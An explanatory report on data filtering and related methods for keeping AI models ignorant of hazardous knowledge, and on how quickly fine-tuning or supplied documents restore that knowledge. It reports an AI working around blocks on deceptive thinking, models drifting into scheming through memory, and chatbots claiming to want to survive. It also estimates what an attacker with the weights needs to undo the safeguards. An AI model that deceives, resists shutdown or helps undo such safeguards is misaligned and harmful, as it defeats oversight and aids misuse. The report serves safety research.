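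Other readers objected that the contest in the story is unfair, because the AI has a strong, considered goal of building its microbe but only a reflex against deception. If it wanted to be honest as much as it wanted to build the microbe, it would use its intelligence for both. It would look for ways its plans might mislead people and be glad to find them early.

Two competing goals can coexist in a rational agent. Suppose an agent has one unit of effort to divide between two goals, and it values progress A on the first and progress B on the second at log A + log B. It will give half its effort to each. If it abandoned either goal, the total value would fall to minus infinity, so it keeps pursuing both.

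A sceptic in the same discussion doubted that training would produce such a balance. Building a microbe is a concrete goal, while being non-deceptive means avoiding a large, vaguely defined class of actions. Developers can penalise only the cases they recognise, so training may produce only reflexes, which the AI would later treat as obstacles. Nobody in the discussion had a reliable way to make an AI want to be honest in the stronger sense, not even those who thought it possible.

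Soares's AI differs from a filtered model because its developers trained it to avoid certain thoughts instead of keeping it ignorant of them, but his argument still partly applies. A general problem-solver may work around gaps in its knowledge as well as blocks on its thinking, if the missing knowledge would help it with a task. The discarded batches are also an actual case of withheld knowledge. Their absence left a pattern in the remaining data, which gave the AI a false and alarming belief that made it search harder. Developers who withhold evidence of their own interventions could cause the same problem in a real system.

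The detour through the network doesn't carry over nearly as well to missing facts. It worked because the AI already had all the information it needed and only had to express it in a form the mechanism didn't recognise. A model that has never seen a laboratory protocol won't find it by translating its problem into another form. The blocked process stalled, but this model's reasoning doesn't stop where its knowledge ends, so it may not notice that anything is missing. *Deep Deceptiveness* therefore gives good reason to expect a capable system to recover useful ideas that follow from what it knows, but much less reason to expect it to recover facts it would have to observe or read.

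### What new knowledge does to conduct

An AI may acquire the withheld knowledge and behave no differently. For example, almost every adult knows that a kitchen knife can kill, but hardly any of them use one that way.

Suppose a model always chooses the option its values rank highest. Withholding k hides one option from it. When the model learns k, it will take that option only if it ranks it above every other option it knows about. In the timer example, the incapable model would then tamper, while the understanding model would still have no reason to.

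So the fourth premise is a claim about u, and the other three don't support it. If developers have only withheld k and have done nothing else about the model's values, they don't know what it will do, and they should worry. But they should worry because of its values, and they would have just as much reason to worry if the model had known k all along.

The best support for this premise is a thought experiment from the debate over open-ended learning. A designer creates human beings 100,000 years ago and wants them to leave as many descendants as possible, so she gives them a desire for sex, among other drives. She tests the design in Africa, where it produces plenty of children, and leaves satisfied. When she returns today, she finds people using birth control pills to have sex without having children.

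People still have the desire she gave them, but few ever wanted as many descendants as possible. Their behaviour had matched her aim partly because they had no reliable way to have sex without having children. It was ignorance-dependent, in this report's terms, and her tests couldn't have revealed this because nobody in them had the pill.

One reply is that the designer never gave people the goal she cared about, and AI developers might do better. They can try to train a value directly, even one about things the model doesn't yet know how to do. People with no idea how to make a plague can be firmly against making one, and learning some microbiology doesn't change their minds. Optimists infer that good values may extend further than abilities do, since it is usually easier to know what people want than how to achieve it. This is encouraging for withholding knowledge, because a developer could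 leave out the method for making a pathogen and still teach the model that nobody should make one.

Pessimists answer that a value that holds up against one new fact may not survive years of learning, because learning can also change what the value applies to. The simple formula with u doesn't account for this. Herd gives the example of a child who discovers that meat comes from killing animals and becomes a vegetarian. The child already cared about animals, and now applies that concern to eating meat. Herd suggests that an AI might similarly conclude that some animals or AI systems count as people, store this as a belief, and from then on apply its commitment to be helpful and harmless to people in a way its developers never intended.

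Learning a fact can change how someone behaves, but the outcome still depends on the values they already had. Many children learn where meat comes from and carry on eating it, while some become vegetarian, which most vegetarians would call a change for the better. The argument for postponement includes no reason to expect that new knowledge will usually push a model towards harm.

Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* (2025) warns that a model might be well aligned, or scheme only occasionally, at release and then become a consistent schemer through updates to its long-term memory. No single piece of knowledge would have to be responsible. One bad session could leave a note that makes the next one slightly worse, and a developer watching for a particular withheld fact would miss the change.

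Herd found only thin evidence that deployed models change in this way. He mentions ChatGPT conversations in which the model, often calling itself Nova, claimed to be self-aware and to want to survive, and notes speculation that its memory feature contributed. He also mentions long conversations between several models that drifted into radical statements, including one in which the models plotted a revolution. He hadn't reproduced or closely studied any of these reports. They suggest that a model's statements about its values can drift over a long conversation, but not that learning a new fact caused the drift or that the model would have acted on those statements.

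Herd points out that researchers wouldn't need very capable agents to study this properly. They could give an agent an existing memory system, let it form new beliefs in a text-based virtual world, and see how its behaviour changed. To test the fourth premise, they could put the withheld item in the notes of one group of agents and a harmless item of the same length in the notes of another. If both groups then behaved equally well, the premise would be false for that model and that item, even if the rest of the argument were true.

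## Whether a model can work out what was left out

People who argue that withholding knowledge only postpones the problem assume that a capable model can work out that knowledge without looking it up. The model might do this by reasoning step by step in its context, where developers can read the steps. It might also draw the conclusion during training by combining hints from many separate documents, which researchers call out-of-context reasoning. This leaves no written steps, so developers may not find out that the model has the knowledge until someone asks a question that draws on it.

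### The unnamed city

Suppose developers delete every statement of a dangerous fact but leave indirect evidence for it. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) used a harmless fact to test whether a model could work out what was missing. They gave Paris a code name, such as "City 50337", and fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on thousands of short questions about its distance and direction from other cities. No example gave the city's real name. They then asked the model what City 50337 was.

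The distances are enough to determine the answer. Every place about 16,960 km from Sydney lies on one circle drawn on the globe, and every place about 11,650 km from Santiago lies on another. The circles cross at two points, one in Paris and one in the Atlantic west of the Outer Hebrides. Paris is about 6,040 km from Kinshasa and the point in the Atlantic is about 7,300 km from it, so a third distance picks out Paris. (The third city must not lie on the great circle through Sydney and Santiago, because every place on that line is equally far from both points.)

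To make the problem harder, the researchers used only cities at least 2,000 km away. They also added a random error of up to 200 km to each distance so that the model couldn't match figures it had memorised. Three such distances would only narrow the hidden city's location to an area hundreds of kilometres wide. But the training data included distances to 500 other cities, and a statistician who averaged out the errors could place the hidden city to within about ten kilometres.

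Ten copies of GPT-3.5 went through this training, each with five hidden cities. On average, they named the right city 56% of the time without first writing out any reasoning. They could also use what they had inferred. When asked for a typical food of the hidden city, with four wrong answers from neighbouring countries among the options, they put 57% of their probability on the right dish, compared with 20% for guessing. Giving a GPT-3.5 without this training up to 200 of the examples in its context didn't help it at all, though the researchers didn't let it reason in steps.

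The trained models probably identified Paris by using GPT-3.5's existing representation of the city, which included its rough distances from other places, rather than by doing geometry. Each training example would have slightly strengthened the link between the code name and whichever existing concept gave the best predictions. Eventually "City 50337" would have worked as another name for Paris, linked to everything else the model had learned about the city.

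This would also explain why GPT-3.5 named Istanbul when the hidden city was Ankara, even if the researchers supplied distances to nearby places in Turkey. Treutlein and colleagues attributed this error to a strong bias toward famous cities, and they chose five famous ones for the main experiment.

A filtered model would have a harder job than GPT-3.5, which had to attach a new name to a concept it already had. The filtered model would have to construct the concept without ever having read about the subject. The study's other tasks give some idea of whether models can do that.

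| Task | Training examples | What the model had to infer | How GPT-3.5 did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | Distances and directions | Which city it was | Named it 56% of the time |
| Coins | Single coin flips | How biased the coin was | Favoured 0.8 over 0.7 every time, but more strongly when 0.8 was right |
| Functions | Inputs and outputs of 19 functions | The definition of each | Right for most simple ones, weak on those that both multiply and add |
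| Mixture of functions | Outputs from either of two unnamed functions | Which two they were | Poor, but better than chance |
| Parity | Whether sums of hidden 0s and 1s were odd or even | Each hidden value | Put 80% probability on the right value, where guessing gives 50% |

The functions task is the most relevant to missing concepts. GPT-3.5 could define even functions such as x + 883, which it had probably rarely seen, so it could put together something fairly new from familiar parts. It was much worse at building on its own conclusions, and beat the baseline by only 6 percentage points when it had to apply one inferred function to the result of another. Some researchers fear that a stronger model could combine such inferences into knowledge far removed from anything in its training text, but GPT-3.5 was not close to being able to do this.

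In 2024 Treutlein and colleagues thought that the models of the time were unlikely to work out anything dangerous this way, because it would take much more complicated inferences. They also found that GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks they gave to both. Developers have long since replaced both models, so the failures in the table are weak evidence of what a model can do today.

### What later experiments added

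Researchers have since found that models draw broad conclusions from narrow training, including conclusions about themselves. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes work by Betley and colleagues in which models trained to pick the risky option in a series of choices could then report that they were risk-takers. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes another of their results, in which a model trained to give 19th-century bird names began to behave as if it were living in the 19th century in other ways too. A filter seems very unlikely to flag a list of bird names.

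Models can also combine a fact from training with evidence they see later. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) trained GPT-4o on the names and habits of fictional chatbots but showed it none of their conversations. When it later saw sample replies, it could correctly name at least one of the chatbots. A model that had read about a company's monitoring software might recognise signs of that software in the same way.

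But this kind of inference is unreliable. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) studied five well-known models in *Generalization or Hallucination?* and concluded that a single mechanism produces both correct and false inferences. The models learn to associate things that occur together, whether or not one causes the other. Suppose everyone a model has read about in Oslo speaks Norwegian and, by coincidence, keeps bees. If the model is then told that a new person lives in Oslo, it may conclude that this person does both. A model that fills a gap in its chemistry this way may fill it with something false, and it would need an independent check to detect the error.

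All of these experiments added facts by fine-tuning. A closer test of withholding is to remove a whole subject from pretraining and see whether the model reconstructs it. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, models whose pretraining data included biology but not medicine scored near chance on medical exams. The biology evidently wasn't enough for these models to work out the medicine, although the largest had only 1.8 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

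### How GPT-2 picked up French

A model doesn't have to infer what was left out if the filter missed a little of it. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) introduced GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on about 8 million web documents. The researchers had removed pages that weren't in English, so they were surprised that GPT-2 could translate a little French.

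A language detector found about 10 megabytes of French in the 40 gigabytes of training text, or one part in 4,000. Some of it was in English documents, often next to a translation. One news item, for example, quoted a Canadian politician's post in French and then translated it.

GPT-2's French was basic. It scored 11.5 from French into English on BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of how closely a translation matches human ones. That beat several systems built to learn translation without paired examples, but the best such system scored 33.5. From English into French, GPT-2 scored 5, slightly worse than replacing each word with its equivalent in an automatically built dictionary.

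A filter that works on whole documents would have to discard the articles around scraps like these to remove them. Suppose the 10 megabytes came in 100-character snippets, each in a different document. GPT-2's documents averaged about 5,000 characters, so the filter would have to delete 500 megabytes of text to remove those 10. That is only a little over 1% of the data, which OpenAI could surely have done without. The loss would matter more if the snippets were about dangerous virology, since much of the text around them would be biology that the developers wanted to keep. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* uses the GPT-2 case to argue for removing individual words and phrases rather than whole documents.

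Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, found the same problem in other supposedly English datasets. Less than 1% of the text could be non-English, which is within the error rate of good language classifiers, but in a large dataset that still came to hundreds of millions of tokens.

The results are also mildly encouraging for filtering. A model's performance in a foreign language depended strongly on how much text in that language had slipped through the filter. So the models seem to have learned mostly from the leaked text, and a better filter would have left them knowing less. French may also be unusually easy to learn from scraps because it shares so much vocabulary with English.

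### Discoveries that no document contained

Filtering training data can't remove knowledge that nobody has written down. By late 2026, models were producing new knowledge in fields where careful thinking is enough. They did this by reasoning at length, which takes them much further than absorbing hints during training.

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published results on lattice cryptography, which protects data using hard problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers designed it to withstand quantum computers. According to Inquisitr's *Anthropic says Claude models found theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption* (2026), unreleased Claude models found a theoretical attack on it.

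CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of outside cryptographers, explains that the attack applies to lattices with a particular algebraic structure. In the simplest case, the number of steps grows roughly like n^(log n), where n is the size of each structured block. This is much slower growth than 2ⁿ. If n doubles from 256 to 512, 2ⁿ becomes 2²⁵⁶ times larger, but n^(log₂ n) becomes only 2¹⁷ (about 130,000) times larger.

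These formulas leave out constants, which are enormous here. CIRG estimates that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest versions of the current US standards. So the attack does not threaten anyone's data for now, though the group expects someone to improve it soon. In July, Anthropic's researchers had already used an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find new attacks. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes one that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers, and another on a cut-down version of the widely used cipher AES.

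A week before the lattice results, Khanna, Putterman and Song (2026), in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*, solved a famous problem about networks. Given a set of points and the cost of each possible connection, a minimum spanning tree is the cheapest way to link all the points. Computer scientists already had a method whose running time was proportional to the size of the network, but it relied on random choices, and they wanted one that didn't. Their best method without randomness was slower by a factor that grows with the network, though it stays below 5 for any network anyone could build.

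Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, says this was a huge open problem for decades and that his wife, also a computer scientist, spent about two years on it. He quotes the authors as saying the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", with "minimal human intellectual intervention". The AI was OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The authors checked its work, then simplified and clarified it.

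Neither discovery is dangerous in itself, but a model that can find an unknown attack on a cipher could presumably rediscover a known one that its developers had filtered out of the training data. Deleting one technique therefore offers little protection if the model is good at the subject.

Removing a whole subject from the training data might still work. As far as anyone has reported, nobody withheld cryptography from Claude or graph theory from Astra, so both could build on decades of human work. A model that had read no cryptography would first have to recreate much of that work, and these results don't show that it could.

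### What thinking can settle

Reasoning can only bring out what is already implicit in the information a model has. A withheld item is **derivable** if the filtered text the model has read leaves only one realistic possibility for it. It is **observational** if that text fits several possibilities, so that someone has to observe the world to find out which is true.

Many items fall in between. For these, the relevant measure is P(k | T), the probability that a perfect reasoner would assign to the right answer after reading only T. In the coins task, for example, the reasoner must tell whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time. It needs at least 122 flips to be right 90% of the time. With only 20 flips, it would be right about 70% of the time, and no model could do better, however intelligent.

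Filters should therefore remove evidence for dangerous facts as well as statements of them. If developers delete every sentence that states a dangerous fact but the remaining text still implies it, a good enough reasoner will work it out. Deleting enough of the evidence limits what any model can conclude from the text, however capable it is. To look for that evidence, developers could estimate which documents contributed most to a dangerous answer, delete them and retrain the model. This would be very expensive for a large model, and it only works for facts they already know to look for.

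**Mathematics and algorithms** are derivable in the strictest sense. A theorem follows from its axioms whatever else T contains, so a filter can make it harder to reach but not unknowable. Many software flaws are similar. The flaw is in the program's code, so if a model can read that code, a filter on hacking manuals only removes advice about where to look.

As with deception, a capable model could probably work out from ordinary writing why it might gather resources or avoid being switched off. Developers who try to keep it from ever thinking of these general strategies will probably fail.

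The natural sciences mix the two kinds. In 1940 the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls worked out on paper that an atomic bomb was feasible and estimated that it would need about 600 grams of uranium-235. Their reasoning was sound, but nobody had measured how readily that form of uranium splits, so they had to assume a value. The true figure for a bare sphere is around 50 kilograms, about 80 times their estimate. They were still right that a bomb was feasible, and that was enough to get a weapons programme started.

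In biology a model would have to rely much more on observation. Whether a given change makes a virus spread more easily depends on cells and immune systems that no simple theory describes, and people have mostly learned such facts by experiment. A model may be able to predict some of them from published measurements of related viruses, so a filter that removes only the most alarming papers leaves useful evidence behind. Practical laboratory skill, such as noticing that a culture looks unhealthy, is harder to work out because much of it was never written down.

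**The details of one institution's tests** are observational too, since general knowledge doesn't settle what people happened to choose.

This protection lasts only while the model can't make the observation itself. An agent working inside a company's network can see how the network is set up, and one directing laboratory experiments can request the missing measurement. Developers who withhold observational facts therefore also have to consider which tools they give the model, because a harmless-looking tool may supply the evidence that the filter removed.

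## How long filtered ignorance of technical facts lasts

If a model can't deduce a technical fact, someone can still teach the model that fact by fine-tuning it or by pasting a document into its context. Researchers have tried both on models trained without a particular subject, usually a harmless one, such as ordinary medicine, that stands in for a dangerous one. Pasting in a document works immediately. Fine-tuning has taken from about a hundred thousand to more than 300 million tokens. The range is this wide partly because the researchers used different tests of when a model has caught up.

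### Filtering one document in twelve

*Deep Ignorance*, the largest of these experiments, came from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. The team wanted a model without the knowledge tested by WMDP-Bio, a set of about 1,200 multiple-choice questions on biology that someone might need before attempting anything dangerous. This knowledge is fairly harmless in itself, so the researchers could be open about their data and release their models.

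Their filter had two stages. The first used a list of about 6,000 terms, which a language model had drawn from 24,453 papers related to biological threats. A simple program kept every document with fewer than two of these terms, which was about 92% of the pretraining documents. In the second stage, a small classifier checked whether the remaining documents were about biological threats. It should keep a page that advises people to cover their mouths to avoid spreading pathogens, for example. The whole process added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

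The team then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, 500 billion in pretraining and 50 billion in midtraining. It trained one on unfiltered data. For the filtered models, the team deleted every pretraining document the list caught (8.42% of the total), without using the classifier. In midtraining, the "strong" filter again deleted everything the list caught (9.36% of documents), while the "weak" filter also used the classifier and deleted 4.96%.

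The researchers gave the quiz in two forms. In one, the prompt lists all four options. In the other, the options never appear together, and the researchers check which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. The filtered models did no better than chance on the second form. On the first, they scored well below the unfiltered model, but not quite as low as models with the best safeguards added after training. The filtered models' general knowledge barely declined, which surprised the researchers, given how much text they had deleted.

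Much of the text that the *Deep Ignorance* filter removed was probably harmless. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that when the filter's classifier catches 98% of hazardous documents, only 44% of what it flags is hazardous.

Chen and colleagues saw a much smaller effect at Anthropic. Filtering out weapons-related text lowered their model's accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so the unfiltered model was only 8.7 points better than guessing. Filtering removed 2.9 of those points, which is the study's headline 33% reduction. The model did not get significantly worse at general knowledge, code or prose.

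Chen and colleagues also found that a classifier can do well in testing and still make a poor filter. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working from written instructions, was the best of their classifiers at sorting harmful documents from harmless ones. It was too expensive to run on the entire training set, so they used it to double-check what a smaller classifier had flagged. The model trained on the filtered data was slightly better at weapons questions than one trained with no filter. They suspect that the test documents, which language models had written, didn't resemble real training text closely enough.

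The two studies may differ mostly in how broadly they filtered. *Deep Ignorance* deleted about one document in twelve, while Chen and colleagues don't say how much they removed. An Anthropic employee who works on misuse later said that removing only text directly about chemical and biological weapons had made little difference. Removing enough to matter would probably have meant losing a lot of ordinary biology and chemistry, and the company didn't think the benefit justified that loss. Outside researchers can't check this account because Anthropic hasn't published the later experiments.

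### Training the knowledge back in

To imitate an attacker who has the weights, *Deep Ignorance* fine-tuned its models on the papers that the quiz questions came from. Two passes through the papers took about 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. By the end, the filtered models had improved but still scored noticeably below the original unfiltered model.

The team compared filtering with circuit breaking, a safeguard added after training that scrambles a model's internal activity whenever it resembles thinking about the forbidden subject. Circuit breaking worked well until the model was fine-tuned, when its score quickly returned to about the level of the unfiltered model. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text soon undid the safeguard, though the same text taught the filtered models nothing about the subject. Circuit breaking, like refusal training, only suppresses knowledge the model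 still has, whereas an attacker with a filtered model has to supply the missing knowledge.

How hard it is to train on 300 million tokens depends on what the attacker lacks, but it takes little computation. That is about 1/1,800 of the text the model was originally trained on. By the usual rule of six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, the attack needs about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations, or roughly a working day on one high-end chip. *Deep Ignorance* acknowledges that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning could almost certainly run thousands more.

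The text would be harder to get. Creating the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000, and a collection of truly dangerous papers might take more expertise to assemble. This would stop many amateurs, but it would be much less of an obstacle to someone who works in the field and already has the papers. Nobody knows how good the text has to be. In its summary of *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI claims only that filtering resists tampering, and doesn't expect that resistance to survive an unlimited supply of good data.

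### Putting the document in front of the model

For the test with documents, *Deep Ignorance* took 1,000 abstracts from the same collection of papers and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each. The questions had to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract but trivial with it. Every model then answered each question both with and without the abstract in its context.

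The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstracts, but did nearly as well as the unfiltered model when given them. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that the small remaining gap may exist because a model does best when it can combine what it reads with what it already knows.

This reading test was easy because each abstract contained the answer, with no irrelevant or conflicting material. A person trying to make a pathogen would need the model to find the right papers, notice what they leave out and work out why an experiment had failed. A filtered model might be much worse than an unfiltered one at those tasks, even with a library to consult, but the experiment didn't test them. Still, the result suggests that a model without background knowledge can understand a dangerous document.

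Circuit breaking did help here. Filtered models that also had it mostly failed the questions even when given the answer, because the scrambling began as soon as they started to process the subject. The two defences therefore partly complement each other, since filtering resists fine-tuning and circuit breaking resists answers supplied in documents. But no defence worked when the researchers fine-tuned the models and also gave them the abstracts, which anyone with the weights can do.

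O'Brien, who led the filtering work for *Deep Ignorance*, has since worried that companies treat filtering as a robust solution. He thinks aggressive filtering may work for a while but "won't hold up as model capabilities improve".

The outlook is better for models that a company runs on its own computers, because the company can monitor the context and stop the model before it answers. When Roland and colleagues posted a summary of their work on removable knowledge, a reader asked whether the approach would still be useful once models could learn continually and work out missing knowledge for themselves. One reply was that a user would first have to give the model a huge amount of virology, which would be expensive and give the company many chances to notice. *Deep Ignorance* also describes an advantage of the open-book result, since a company could connect the model to a restricted library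 for vetted scientists and give everyone else the same model without the library.

### Deleting words instead of documents

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford tried to avoid the drawbacks of whole-document filters by removing medical content word by word while keeping biology. A classifier used the surrounding text to decide whether each token was medical, because "virus" might appear in a passage on influenza or one on computer security.

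The researchers handled the marked tokens in two ways. **Masking** leaves the medical words in the text but never rewards the model for predicting them. This keeps sentences readable, but the model can still learn something from the words when it uses them to predict what follows. **Removal** prevents this by also replacing the words with a placeholder, which leaves gaps in the text.

For the same loss of medical ability, both methods preserved more of the models' ability in biology than document filtering did. In the largest models, which had 1.8 billion parameters, removal produced what the paper calls a 7,000-fold compute slowdown, compared with about 30-fold for document filtering.

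The researchers got these figures by measuring the filtered model's loss (the average penalty for poor predictions) on medical text, then estimating how much computation an ordinary, unfiltered training run would need to reach the same loss. After removal, the unfiltered run would need about 1/7,000 of the computation the filtered model had used. In this kind of training, the amount of text grows in proportion to the model's size, so computation grows with the square of the size. The 1.8-billion-parameter model therefore predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with roughly 20 million parameters (1.8 billion divided by √7,000). After document filtering, its predictions were closer to those of an unfiltered model with 330 million. The smallest model in the main series had 61 million parameters, so the 7,000 figure probably depends on extending a trend line below the range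 the researchers tested.

The models' answers to health questions make the figure easier to believe. One filtered model said that bone cysts are a type of bacteria, then repeated the word "bacteria" several times.

An attacker would not need 7,000 times as much computation to restore the knowledge. The researchers measured the difficulty of restoring it separately, by fine-tuning each model on medical papers until it predicted them as well as the unfiltered model did. They compared the filters with RMU, an unlearning method that pushes a finished model's internal response to the unwanted subject towards random noise. For models with 1.8 billion parameters, document filtering took 1.5 times as many fine-tuning tokens to overcome as RMU, masking 3 times as many and removal 13 times as many. Removal therefore took about nine times as many tokens to reverse as document filtering, although their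 compute slowdowns differ by a factor of more than 200.

Before the attack, RMU looked like the most thorough method because it had a much higher loss on medical text than any filtered model. Most of that loss disappeared almost as soon as fine-tuning began.

All of this assumes a good classifier. When the researchers deliberately swapped some of its labels, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. They could compensate by deleting more data, but this made the model somewhat worse at everything.

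### Confining the subject to removable parts

Mislabelled text is a reason to let the model read everything but control which part of the network learns the dangerous subject. Shilov and colleagues did this with selective gradient masking. They reserved a small part of each layer for the unwanted subject. When the model read text labelled as biology, training changed only the reserved part. When it read text labelled as something else, they switched off the reserved part, so the rest of the network learned to work without it. Text with no clear label could change any of the weights. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

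This method works well even when some labels are missing, because the reserved part is already good at biology by the time the model trains on an unlabelled biology article. Most of the learning from that article then happens in the reserved part too. The researchers measured this by training a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted subject. In one run, 144 million tokens of Spanish had no label. After the researchers deleted the reserved part, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on fewer than a million tokens of it. If an ordinary filter had missed the same text, the model would have learned from all 144 million tokens.

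They also removed biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. An attacker had to fine-tune the model on 92 million tokens of biology to restore the knowledge, which is about two-thirds of the roughly 137 million tokens in Wikipedia's biology articles. A strict filter that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science took the same amount to undo, while a filter that removed only biology took 85 million tokens and RMU took 13 million. The developer needed 5% or 6% more computation to reach the same general ability.

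*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), from AE Studio and Anthropic, extended the idea to several subjects at once. Its method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), gives each layer a large core and four small modules, which are blocks of neurons that a developer can delete. There is one module each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language that stands in for specialised code. The virology module learns from every batch of virology text, while the core learned from only about half of them in the main experiment. On general text, the researchers sometimes switched on a random module so that the core would work equally well with or without it.

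Each of GRAM's four modules can be present or absent, so one training run gives 2⁴ = 16 possible models, while filtering would need 16 runs. In models with 800 million parameters, deleting a module removed its subject about as well as filtering did, and general ability stayed close to normal. With the labels removed from half the training data, GRAM removed the subjects much more cleanly than filtering did.

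GRAM resisted fine-tuning about as well as filtering did, but the attack used only 512 passages, or about half a million tokens. Roland and colleagues say that an attacker with much more data should expect to recover some of the knowledge from any of these models. They also judged the models by how well the models predicted text. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has tested GRAM on practical tasks or at the scale of its commercial models.

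An early test on children's stories shows how little a method like this can remove when a subject overlaps heavily with everything else. The researchers withheld stories about deadlines and time limits. A filtered model still predicted such stories as well as an ordinary model 65% of the way through training, and a GRAM model did as well as one 61% of the way through. A reader of other stories already knows most of what there is to know about a story with a deadline. Some dangerous biology may overlap with ordinary biology in the same way, and Anthropic regards this as an unsolved problem for both methods.

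GRAM also creates a security problem. A company that offers virology to trusted customers has to store the virology module, and a thief who stole the complete weights would get it too. Filtered models don't carry that risk because the knowledge was never in them.

### Training against the missing subject

A filtered model learns nothing from the text its developers deleted. Glarou and Jaggi asked whether that text could be used to make the subject harder to relearn. Their method, DETER, first uses an ordinary document filter to remove the most medical 20% of the training text. Then, after every 50 steps of normal training, the model takes one reversed step on some of the deleted documents, which changes its weights to make it worse at predicting them.

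They then counted how many tokens of medical papers each model needed before it could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. For their largest models, with 1.03 billion parameters, the count was 0.10 million with filtering alone, 0.15 million with filtering followed by RMU, 0.23 million with medicine removed token by token, and 2.09 million with DETER. DETER's count was about 20 times that of filtering alone.

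Both amounts are small in absolute terms, as Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge, although the ratio between them is impressive. At about three-quarters of a word per token, 0.10 million tokens is the length of a short novel, and 2.09 million is around 20 of them. Glarou and Jaggi also acknowledge that the attack succeeded against every method they tried. Someone who could collect 2.09 million tokens of medical papers could also collect ten times as many.

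DETER's advantage over token removal also depends on the test. The two methods were about equal after a longer attack when measured by the probability the models assigned to correct answers to medical questions. DETER also did some damage to biology, the closest subject meant to be kept, though less than token removal or RMU at the largest size. Nobody has yet explained why DETER slows relearning.

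### When a subject counts as relearned

These studies give very different impressions of how long filtered ignorance lasts. The table shows what it took for an attacker to overcome document filtering, which all three tested.

| Study | Parameters | Withheld subject | Model counts as caught up when it matches an unfiltered model on | Tokens needed | Share of original training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
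| *Deep Ignorance* | 6.9 billion | Biology related to biological threats | Quiz questions | More than 300 million | More than 0.05% |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Biology | Predicting Wikipedia articles | 85 to 92 million | 2.3% to 2.5% |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03 billion | Medicine | Predicting medical papers | 0.10 million | 0.0005% |

In the Wikipedia experiment, a single fine-tuning step used 260,000 tokens of biology. The filtered model in the last row caught up after fewer than half that many tokens.

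The models and subjects differ, but much of the gap probably comes from the tests. Glarou and Jaggi's unfiltered model had learned from educational web pages, so it was not especially familiar with the style of research papers. The attacker fine-tuned a filtered model on research papers and tested it on others. That model could catch up partly by learning their style, without learning much medicine. In the Wikipedia experiment, every model had already been trained on millions of encyclopedia articles, so a filtered model could gain little from learning the style and had to learn biology to catch up.

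Researchers use loss on text because it is sensitive enough to detect small changes in small models. But loss is an average over every word, and most words in a medical paper are ordinary English, so it doesn't show whether the model has learned the few facts that matter. A quiz tests facts directly, but small models score near chance with or without filtering. Quizzes also only test whether a model can recognise a right answer, which is very different from helping someone do laboratory work.

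A third measure is how much training a model needs to relearn the facts, and neither of the other two predicts it well. The clearest evidence comes from a side experiment by Glarou and Jaggi with two versions of DETER at 113 million parameters. The versions differed only in whether the forward and backward steps shared the running averages that a training algorithm keeps. Loss on medical papers rose by 10.99 when the steps shared them and by 0.47 when they did not. Both models still took about 1.6 times as many tokens to restore as a filtered model did, although a tester who looked only at loss would have thought the first far more ignorant.

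A developer who wants to know whether published weights are safe therefore has to attack them. The *Deep Ignorance* attack is the most relevant to misuse, because it was long and ended with a test of factual knowledge. But the researchers ran it on models without the usual post-training to follow instructions, and they tested harmless facts. Chen and colleagues were concerned with real weapons, but left resistance to fine-tuning for future work.

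### Whether larger models stay ignorant longer

Before an attack, filtering appears more effective in larger models. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* found that the compute slowdown increased with model size for both document and token filtering. Roland and colleagues found the same trend for GRAM and filtering across seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. A larger unfiltered model learns more about the withheld subject, so the gap between it and a filtered model of the same size is wider.

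The results for relearning depend on how one counts, as Glarou and Jaggi's results at the two ends of their range show. They trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter.

| | 113 million parameters | 1.03 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens to relearn after filtering | 0.13 million | 0.10 million |
| The same, as a share of training tokens | 0.006% | 0.0005% |
| Tokens to relearn after DETER | 0.39 million | 2.09 million |
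| The same, as a share of training tokens | 0.017% | 0.010% |

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* found that larger models needed slightly fewer training tokens to regain knowledge withheld by filtering alone. As a share of the original training, the amount needed fell about twelvefold. This share shrank as models grew, whichever method had removed the knowledge. Restoring the larger filtered model still took an attacker about seven times as much computation, because larger models use more computation to process each token.

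An attacker who struggles to find suitable text will care most about the number of tokens needed, and filtering alone doesn't seem to raise that number as models grow. DETER raised it more than fivefold, but the number still shrank as a share of the original training.

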